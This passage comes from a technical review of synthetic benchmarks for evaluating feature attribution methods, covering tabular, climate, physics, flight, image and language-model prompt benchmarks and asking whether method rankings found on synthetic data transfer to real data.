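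The comparison with random scores is too easy to pass. The random scores had a variance of 1, so two sets of them differ by about 2 on average, whatever the data. L2X, a method that selects informative features, had the smallest difference, below 0.001. Its weights add up to 1 over 11 features, so they are all small and cannot differ much. Yet L2X did no better than random scores on the copy's faithfulness test.

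More importantly, this experiment compares explanations, and it does not show that an evaluation would reach the same verdict on both datasets. Liu and colleagues could not compare the evaluation scores because computing them accurately requires the real wines' distribution, which nobody knows. These are some of the scores on the copy, for a decision tree:

| Metric (higher is better) | Random | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE |
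|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | −0.007 | **0.534** | 0.528 | 0.368 | 0.034 |
| Correlation with exact Shapley values | 0.004 | 0.825 | **0.945** | 0.745 | 0.685 |
| A version of ROAR | 0.698 | 0.780 | 0.549 | 0.738 | **0.818** |

SHAPR comes first on one metric and below random on another, and MAPLE wins on ROAR with almost no faithfulness.

### Ocean temperatures with a known rule

Climate scientists often predict regional weather from maps of sea-surface temperature. These maps contain strong correlations between both neighbouring and distant areas. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps with the correlations found in real monthly observations. Each map has 458 cells, and each cell records how far the temperature is above or below normal.

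They then invented the climate's response. It is a sum of one function per cell:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}), \qquad C_i(0) = 0$$

Each $C_i$ is piecewise linear with random slopes, so warming and cooling can have effects of different sizes. Neighbouring cells have similar functions, as they might in a real ocean. Cell $i$ contributes exactly $C_i(x_i)$ relative to normal temperatures, which is the reference answer. The benchmark combines correlated features, many weak causes and a fairly high dimension.

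A neural network trained on 900,000 of these maps explained just over 99% of the variation in the response, compared with 65% for linear regression. Mamalakis and colleagues found that the correlation between each attribution map and the reference averaged about 0.8 for input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It was close to zero for the gradient and SmoothGrad, which do not measure contributions. Another form of layer-wise relevance propagation, popular for classification, mixed up positive and negative contributions.

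The additive rule makes the reference clear, but it also removes most disagreements between methods. If the network had learned $F$ exactly, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and occlusion with a zero baseline would all return $C_i(x_i)$. The benchmark can detect a method that loses signs or measures something else, but it cannot test how methods divide credit between features that act together.

The average of 0.8 for Integrated Gradients therefore reflects differences between the network and the rule. The network explained 99% of the variation, but this did not ensure that it relied on the right cells.

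### Different networks, different cells

Krell and colleagues investigated those differences by strengthening the correlations in nine steps. They used four dataset sizes, from 1,000 to a million maps, and trained ten networks for each combination, 360 in total.

Stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement with the reference. With 1,000 maps, average agreement rose at first, probably because the task became easier. But agreement also varied much more, so some explanations matched the reference closely and others hardly at all. With a million maps, agreement was consistently high even under strong correlation.

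This need not contradict the falling scores in XAI-Bench, because the two benchmarks have different references. In the ocean benchmark, a cell's contribution is $C_i(x_i)$ however strongly the cell correlates with its neighbours. XAI-Bench's faithfulness metric compares attribution scores with changes in output that depend on the correlation between features.

Krell and colleagues attribute the wider variation to the Rashomon effect, in which different networks rely on different neighbouring cells, rather than to the attribution methods. In support of this, tests of faithfulness to each network did not get clearly worse as correlation rose. Agreement with the reference also improved substantially when the researchers combined cells into 2 × 2 blocks, so that a network relying on the wrong cell in the right block was scored as correct.

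They also found that running SHAP on whole blocks gave almost the same result as adding up its scores for single cells, and took this as further evidence that correlation had not distorted SHAP's scores. This is weaker evidence, because the two calculations agree by definition for an additive function. On the fog network, whose inputs probably interact, different groupings gave very different explanations.

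### Interactions from known physics

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, test attributions on a rule with interactions. They use the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of convection with three variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Because of the products $xz$ and $xy$, the effect of one variable depends on another. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the system a short time ahead. Because the equations are known, they could calculate how a small change in the starting state affects the true forecast. From this they built separate references for gradients, for methods like input times gradient, and for methods with an explicit baseline, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Gradient scores were almost uncorrelated with scores from methods like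 input times gradient (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02), so a single reference would not have suited both groups.

The reference attributions describe the physics, so a mismatch can come from the network as well as from the attribution method. The network explained 99.99% of the variation, but its attributions could differ most from the physics where its forecasts were best. The rule is more realistic, but the system has only three variables.

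### Artificial flights built from real ones

Most real problems have no known equations. *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (Islam, Weber and colleagues, 2025) starts from real records instead. Its dataset covers 7.6 million European flights, and the task is to predict take-off delay.

They sorted the flights into six clusters and picked 300 at random from each. They made 100 variants of each selected flight by adding noise with an average of zero to its continuous features, leaving categories such as the airport unchanged. They then gave each of the resulting 180,000 artificial flights a delay drawn at random from the range of its cluster.

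The continuous features stayed close to the originals, with an average divergence of about 0.10. Islam and colleagues compare this favourably with the 0.20 for the wines, but the artificial flights are slightly altered copies of real ones, so they were bound to be similar. The divergence also does not measure whether the features still affect the delay as before. The random draw removes any such effect within a cluster. For example, if a late incoming aircraft adds ten minutes to the delay of otherwise similar flights, the artificial data no longer shows this.

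The reference answer does not come from the generating procedure either. Islam and colleagues take it from AddCBR, a nearest-neighbour model that uses the feature importances $\omega_j$ of the model under study. It divides the predicted delay $\hat{y}$ among the features:

$$\phi_j = \hat{y}\, \frac{x_j\, \omega_j}{\sum_k x_k\, \omega_k}$$

AddCBR, the reference here, is itself an attribution method with its own assumptions. It does not allow negative importances, so if all the feature values and the predicted delay are positive, no feature can count against a delay. Extra time on the ground before departure would get a positive score even if it made the flight more punctual. SHAP's rankings agreed with AddCBR's slightly better than LIME's did (0.852 against 0.844, on a scale up to 1). This is weak evidence that SHAP is more faithful, because it only measures agreement with AddCBR on one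 dataset.

### What means and correlations leave out

Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between realistic data and available ground truth. A simple calculation shows why matching the statistics of a dataset does not remove it. Let $x$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and compare two possible labels:

$$y_A = \frac{x^2 - 1}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y_B = \text{random noise with mean 0 and variance 1}$$

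Both labels have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with $x$, but $x$ determines $y_A$, while $y_B$ is independent of $x$. A generator that matches only means and correlations could therefore replace a dataset in which $x$ predicts the label with one in which it doesn't.

The wine copy avoids this failure because its labels come from a nearest-neighbour model, which can fit a curve. But the model replaces the unknown rule with a different one. An ordinary nearest-neighbour model weights every rescaled measurement equally when finding similar wines, so a measurement with no effect on real quality can influence the simulated rating. An attribution method that credits this measurement would be correct for the copy but wrong for real wine. The copy also loses some of the label noise, because it gives identical wines identical ratings, whereas real tasters may disagree. The normal distribution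 is another simplification, since it can produce wines with negative concentrations.

Semi-natural datasets keep real inputs, so they don't need a fitted generator, but their labels usually depend on a simple planted cue. Researchers who need a synthetic copy could label the same artificial inputs with several plausible rules, such as an additive rule, a rule with interactions and a rule with redundant features. If the best attribution method changes with the rule, the ranking depends on the choice of rule, which nobody has checked against the real data.

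## Whether results from synthetic data carry over to real data

People usually read a synthetic benchmark to choose an attribution method for a real model. A result transfers if it also holds for that model. The result can be a failure ("Integrated Gradients assigns attribution to the background when its baseline is black"), a ranking ("Integrated Gradients beats LIME") or a score ("Integrated Gradients puts 70% of its attribution on the right pixels").

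A failure transfers if its cause is also present in the real model. A ranking transfers only if several methods keep their order, and a score transfers only if the errors stay the same size. Scores are therefore the least likely to transfer. In the intervention framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the gradient's similarity to the reference was 0.980 on tables and 0.378 on silhouettes, so the score on tables would not have predicted the score on silhouettes.

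### What a single failure proves

Zhang and colleagues write down the logic of their test on the colour counter. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, $\mathcal{A}(f, D)$ the attributions that a method gives for model $f$ on dataset $D$, and $M$ a measure of faithfulness. The method is faithful for the whole class at level $\gamma$ if

$$M\big(\mathcal{A}(f, D), f, D\big) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for all } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

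One model that scores below $\gamma$ refutes this claim. One model that scores above it proves nothing about the others.

Passing many tests doesn't prove the claim either. Suppose a method passes on 20 networks drawn at random from the class. If the method would fail on 14% of the class, the chance of 20 passes in a row is $0.86^{20}$, or about 5%, so we could not confidently rule out a failure rate that high. Networks that researchers design by hand are not random draws, so passing on them doesn't provide even this weak guarantee.

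Whether a method's failure on one model refutes a claim also depends on which models the claim covers. Zhang and colleagues gave their colour counter standard layers and a realistic size, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, so that it would count as an ordinary image classifier. For comparison, ResNet-8, a small standard network, has 10 layers and about 1.2 million parameters. But the colour counter was never trained, so a method's failure on it does not refute the narrower claim that the method works on trained networks.

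The result can also depend on the threshold $\gamma$. LIME passes the test at $\gamma = 0.5$ but fails at 0.6 when an algorithm called Quickshift groups the pixels, and it passes at both thresholds when a newer algorithm, SAM, groups them.

### When a failure matters for a trained network

Whether a failure on synthetic data carries over to real data depends on its cause. The gradient's failure on $1 - e^{-5x}$ can recur in any network whose output levels off, and a user can check for it by changing the feature's value and watching the output. DeepLIFT's missing normalisation step was a software fault, so it also affected trained networks, although the error there was very small. Integrated Gradients failed the conflict test because a single hidden unit had switched off, and that failure mostly disappeared when a trained network performed the same task.

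Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of the failures they had found on synthetic data in VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. DeepSHAP gave positive and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of similar colour on the same object, as it had on the colour counter. Integrated Gradients highlighted different objects when the baseline changed. The resemblance suggests that the failures carry over to real data, but nobody knows which pixels VGG16 uses, so DeepSHAP's mix of positive and negative scores could be correct.

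Randomising a network's weights gives better evidence, because researchers can do it to any trained network. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, ran this check on eight image datasets. A method failed if its maps before and after randomisation had a rank correlation above 0.2. Guided Backprop and a combination of it with Grad-CAM failed on all eight datasets, so failure on any one would have predicted failure on the others. XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, passed on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the only dataset on which its developers had run the check, but failed on other datasets. The network also changed between datasets, from a small one for the digits to a ResNet for photographs, so either the data or the network could explain why XRAI's results differed.

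Some apparent failures of attribution methods are caused by faults in the benchmark. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a software package that plants features in artificial time series and records where they are. Baer warns that generating the data this way can introduce other differences between the classes, which a model may use as a shortcut.

Suppose one class contains an upward bump and the other a wave that averages zero. The bump averages 1.5 over 30 of the 100 time points, so it raises the mean of the series by 0.45. If the researcher shifts every series to a mean of zero, the other 70 points in the first class drop by 0.45, while those in the second class don't change. A network can then tell the classes apart from points outside the planted window. An attribution that highlights those points would be faithful, but the benchmark would count it as an error. Baer's example dataset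 has a bump in one class and a wave in the other and is standardised, so it could contain this shortcut if the package standardises each series separately.

### Rankings on real photographs

A synthetic benchmark can predict how attribution methods rank on real data only if the ranking is consistent across real settings. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests how much it varies. Its benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers eight attribution methods, six convolutional networks and four datasets: ImageNet, satellite images, and photographs of food and places. The benchmark removes pixels in order of attribution score, either highest or lowest first, and measures the loss of accuracy. The paper uses 13 pairings of network and dataset, each with both removal orders, which gives 26 rankings.

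They compared rankings by Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Duan and colleagues call it strong above 0.8, moderate from 0.6 to 0.8 and weak below that. For nine pairings, made from three networks and three datasets, they changed one thing at a time:

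| What changed | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 18 | 2 |
| The dataset | 18 | 5 |
| The order of removal | 9 | 0 |

Both strong correlations between networks came from the same pair, ResNet-18 and Inception-v4, on the food photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation came last on ImageNet with Inception-v4 when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, but did much better with two other networks.

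The threshold of 0.8 is demanding for eight methods. If the first method drops to fifth place and the next four each move up one, $\sum d_i^2$ is $16 + 4 = 20$ and the correlation is 0.76. Duan and colleagues would not call this correlation strong, even though the other seven methods stay in the same order. Their counts therefore show that the exact ranking is unreliable, but the rankings may still largely agree.

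Duan and colleagues repeated four of the cases with ROAD, which removes pixels in a different way. None of the correlations between the four rankings was strong, so ROAD did no better than the simpler removal.

Rankings were much steadier within a single training run. For ResNet-18 on the satellite images, the ranking after 200 rounds of training had only one difference from the rankings after 100 and 150. The variation between networks and datasets is therefore unlikely to be just measurement noise. This does not show that a network retrained from a new random start would give the same ranking, because a network keeps much of what it has learned from one stage of a run to the next.

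Duan and colleagues also combined the 26 rankings into a leaderboard. The difference between two methods' scores is meant to equal the log-odds that the first beats the second:

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log \frac{P(p \text{ beats } q)}{1 - P(p \text{ beats } q)}$$

Input times gradient came first with a score of 2.32, and Integrated Gradients came second with 2.07. The gap of 0.25 implies that input times gradient beats Integrated Gradients in only about 56% of cases. Deconvolution, an older method related to Guided Backprop, came last with −3.97. The next-lowest score was −0.97, which implies that even the second-worst method beats Deconvolution about 95% of the time. The leaderboard therefore gives good reason to avoid Deconvolution but little reason to prefer input times gradient to Integrated Gradients. Ten of the 26 cases use satellite photographs, so the results are also weighted towards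 that kind of image.

Gevaert and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP ranked in opposite order on MNIST and ImageNet, so choosing between them by their MNIST results would have meant picking the worse method for ImageNet. DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT and takes more computation, beat it on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs by most metrics. On MNIST digits, DeepLIFT won on a majority of images by almost every metric.

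### How much one benchmark can predict

Disagreement between real settings puts a limit on every benchmark. Suppose we have rankings from $k$ real settings, and the average correlation between pairs of them is $\bar{\rho}$. Whatever ranking a benchmark produces, its average correlation with the $k$ real ones is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k - 1)\bar{\rho}}{k}}.$$

This upper bound follows from treating each list of ranks as a vector, with its mean subtracted and its length scaled to 1. The correlation between two rankings is then the dot product of their vectors. The benchmark's average correlation is the dot product of its vector with the mean of the $k$ real-data vectors. Because the benchmark's vector has length 1, this dot product cannot exceed the length of that mean, which is the expression above.

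With ten real settings, the limit is 0.74 if the average correlation between them is 0.5, and 0.57 if it is 0.25. Better synthetic data cannot raise these limits, which also apply to a benchmark made of real photographs. It is therefore fairer to judge a synthetic ranking against how well one real setting predicts another than to expect it to correlate perfectly with a real ranking.

The limit applies to an average over settings, so a benchmark designed for one network and dataset could still predict that case well. For this reason, Gevaert and colleagues advise practitioners to evaluate the methods on their own dataset.

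### The same methods on silhouettes and tables

We can calculate such a correlation from the results of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who tested five methods on both bird silhouettes and tables of numbers. The ranks below use similarity and AUC, their measure of whether important pixels rank above random ones.

| Method | Tables, similarity | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
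| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| KernelSHAP | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| LIME | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The ranking on tables has a correlation of about 0.67 with the similarity ranking on silhouettes, after allowing for the tie, but −1 with the AUC ranking. These results could therefore be used to argue for or against transfer, depending on which of the two rankings is chosen for the comparison.

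The change of score does not explain all of this. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also report the Kullback-Leibler divergence for both kinds of data. This score measures how much information about the reference the attribution loses, and the two rankings it produces have a correlation of −0.9.

The correlation of 0.67 is also imprecise, because the top three methods are almost tied on silhouettes. With 470 images, the standard error of each average is about 0.02, ten times the gap between these methods. Depending on how the three are ordered, the correlation with the tables ranges from 0.6 to 1.

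Both datasets are synthetic, so these numbers don't measure transfer to real data. They do show that a ranking can depend heavily on the setting and the score, even on synthetic data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recommend their benchmarks as a complement to evaluation in real applications.

### Studies with both synthetic and real data

A direct test of transfer would rank the same methods on both kinds of data. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, comes close. The paper proposes a variant of input times gradient that filters the gradient first. It collects the gradients $g_i$ of $n$ training records in a matrix,

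$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top,$$

and removes the matrix's weakest directions to get $M_K$. The score of feature $j$ is then $(x_j - x'_j)(g M_K)_j$, where $g$ is the gradient at the input and $x'$ is the average training record. The filter favours directions in which the network is sensitive across the whole dataset.

The synthetic part has three tasks with 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. The reference answer comes from the rule that generated the labels, and each method's score is its rank correlation with that reference. The real part uses Adult, a dataset for predicting people's incomes, and a dataset of credit card defaults. These datasets have no reference answer, so Katakam used ROAR. The score is the area under the retrained networks' accuracy curve, and lower is better.

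| Method | Linear task (higher is better) | Interaction task (higher is better) | Adult (lower is better) | Credit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | **0.707** | **0.534** | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | **0.3743** |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.432 | **0.3940** | 0.3813 |
| Input times gradient | 0.521 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |

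The new method came first on every synthetic task, last on Adult and third on Credit. These are the rank correlations between the synthetic and real results:

| | Adult | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear task | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| Interaction task | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The methods rank in the same order on the third synthetic task, a nonlinear rule, as on the interaction task. Results on the two real datasets, Adult and Credit, have a correlation of −0.5, so Adult would also have predicted the results on Credit poorly.

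These numbers are limited evidence, because two random orders of five methods have a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, about 23% of the time. The gaps on the real data are also tiny. On Adult, the best and worst methods differ by 0.0065, and Katakam concludes that all five find comparably important features. For four of the five methods, removing the top 5% to 10% of features slightly raised accuracy, from 81.5% to about 82%, so ROAR is not measuring feature importance well at that stage.

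Katakam explains the difference by what each evaluation measures. The synthetic reference scores each record separately, while this version of ROAR averages the attributions over all records and tests a single ranking of features. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the real data can neither confirm nor refute the new method's lead.

AGOP-IxG's lead on synthetic data is also open to question, because the reference is based on the rule that generated the labels, which the network may not follow exactly. On the nonlinear and interaction tasks, the networks classified every training record correctly but only about 85% of the test records, so they had probably memorised some noise and may have used irrelevant features to do it. AGOP-IxG gave those features the smallest share of the attribution, which raises its benchmark score. If a network does use them, a method that gives them more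 credit could be more faithful.

Domeniconi and colleagues also tested the same attribution methods on synthetic and real data, but their reference for the ImageNet photographs was ARCC, the metric they had validated against the outlines of their pasted shapes. The two references are therefore not independent, and the two sets of results could agree simply because both references give higher scores to maps that highlight small areas.

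In their ImageNet results, the ranking of methods depends heavily on the network. Of the ten unmodified methods, DeepLIFT had the best ARCC score on VGG11, a convolutional network (0.54), and the worst on Swin-Tiny, a transformer (0.07). The rankings of all ten methods on the two networks have a correlation of about −0.28, even though the metric was the same and both tests used real photographs. A synthetic benchmark that used only one of these networks could not have predicted the results for both.

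Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on brain scans with artificial lesions, which were a more independent reference. Its lead on the synthetic shapes did not carry over to whole scans. The result is informative, but a scan with an artificial lesion is only partly real data.

### Planted answers in prompts for language models

An attribution method for a language model scores each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text so far by how much it mattered to the next token. Researchers test such methods by planting the answer in a known part of the prompt. *TracLLM* (2025) hides short statements in a long text, asks a model a question that depends on them, and checks whether its method can find the statements from the model's output. The method succeeds in this "needle in a haystack" test.

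Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, built 2,000 prompts that each join a passage from a story to a passage from a science text and end with a question about the science. In one example, the story describes a woman returning to her village after a storm, the science passage explains that photosynthesis mainly occurs in leaves, and the question asks where it occurs. The attribution should fall on the science passage. The reference consists of the words that two other language models both marked as relevant.

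The score is defined as the share of attribution on the marked science words minus the share on the story. The shares add up to at most 1, so the score cannot exceed 1. Yet the published scores run from 4.25 to 5.10 for the new method and from 3.35 to 3.78 for the runner-up. The calculation must differ from the definition, so the sizes of these scores mean little, and it is unclear how far to trust the ranking.

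Another problem with the photosynthesis example is that a language model could answer without the passage, because its training data probably stated many times that photosynthesis occurs in leaves. A faithful attribution would then highlight the question, and the benchmark would count this as a mistake. The same problem arose with the network that ignored half of the planted objects. Researchers can check whether the model relies on the science passage by deleting it and seeing whether the answer changes.

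Invented facts would avoid the problem from the start. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses them for a related task, tracing what a model has learned to particular training documents. It trains models on invented facts that were absent from their earlier training data, so the documents that define each fact are the only possible source. Invented facts in a prompt would similarly prevent a model from answering from memory, though it might still guess.

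Even when a model uses the planted evidence, its final token may not depend on that evidence directly. In one task from *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024), a prompt lists ten words with a number for each, then repeats one of the words, and the model has to give its number. Only one of the ten examples is needed. If the model first writes out its reasoning, some of the attribution can move from the examples to the reasoning. This may be faithful, since a model that has just written "the matching example gives 6" can copy the 6 from that sentence. The paper concludes that conventional attribution methods are hard to apply to prompts like these.

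Tests with planted answers also favour evidence that sits in a single span of text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found several older ones competitive on tasks where a single span contains the answer, as it does in all needle tests. In a film review, the evidence for a positive or negative verdict may be spread over many sentences, and a method that is good at finding one relevant sentence may not be good at weighing evidence from many.

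For ordinary text, researchers instead measure how the output changes when they remove tokens. Pramanik and colleagues apply two such metrics to existing datasets, using each token's attribution to set the probability of keeping or removing it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that this kind of metric can favor a method because its attributions are larger. Suppose one method gives four tokens attributions of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and another gives them exactly half as much. The tokens' relative importance is the same under both methods, but when the attributions set the probability of keeping a token, the first method keeps two tokens on average and the second only one. The model's output will usually stay closer to the original with two tokens, so the first method looks more faithful. The paper proposes rescaling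 the attributions so that every method keeps the same expected amount of text. Without that correction, even if a method scored best on both the planted prompts and the ordinary text, the second result would be weak evidence that the first had transferred.
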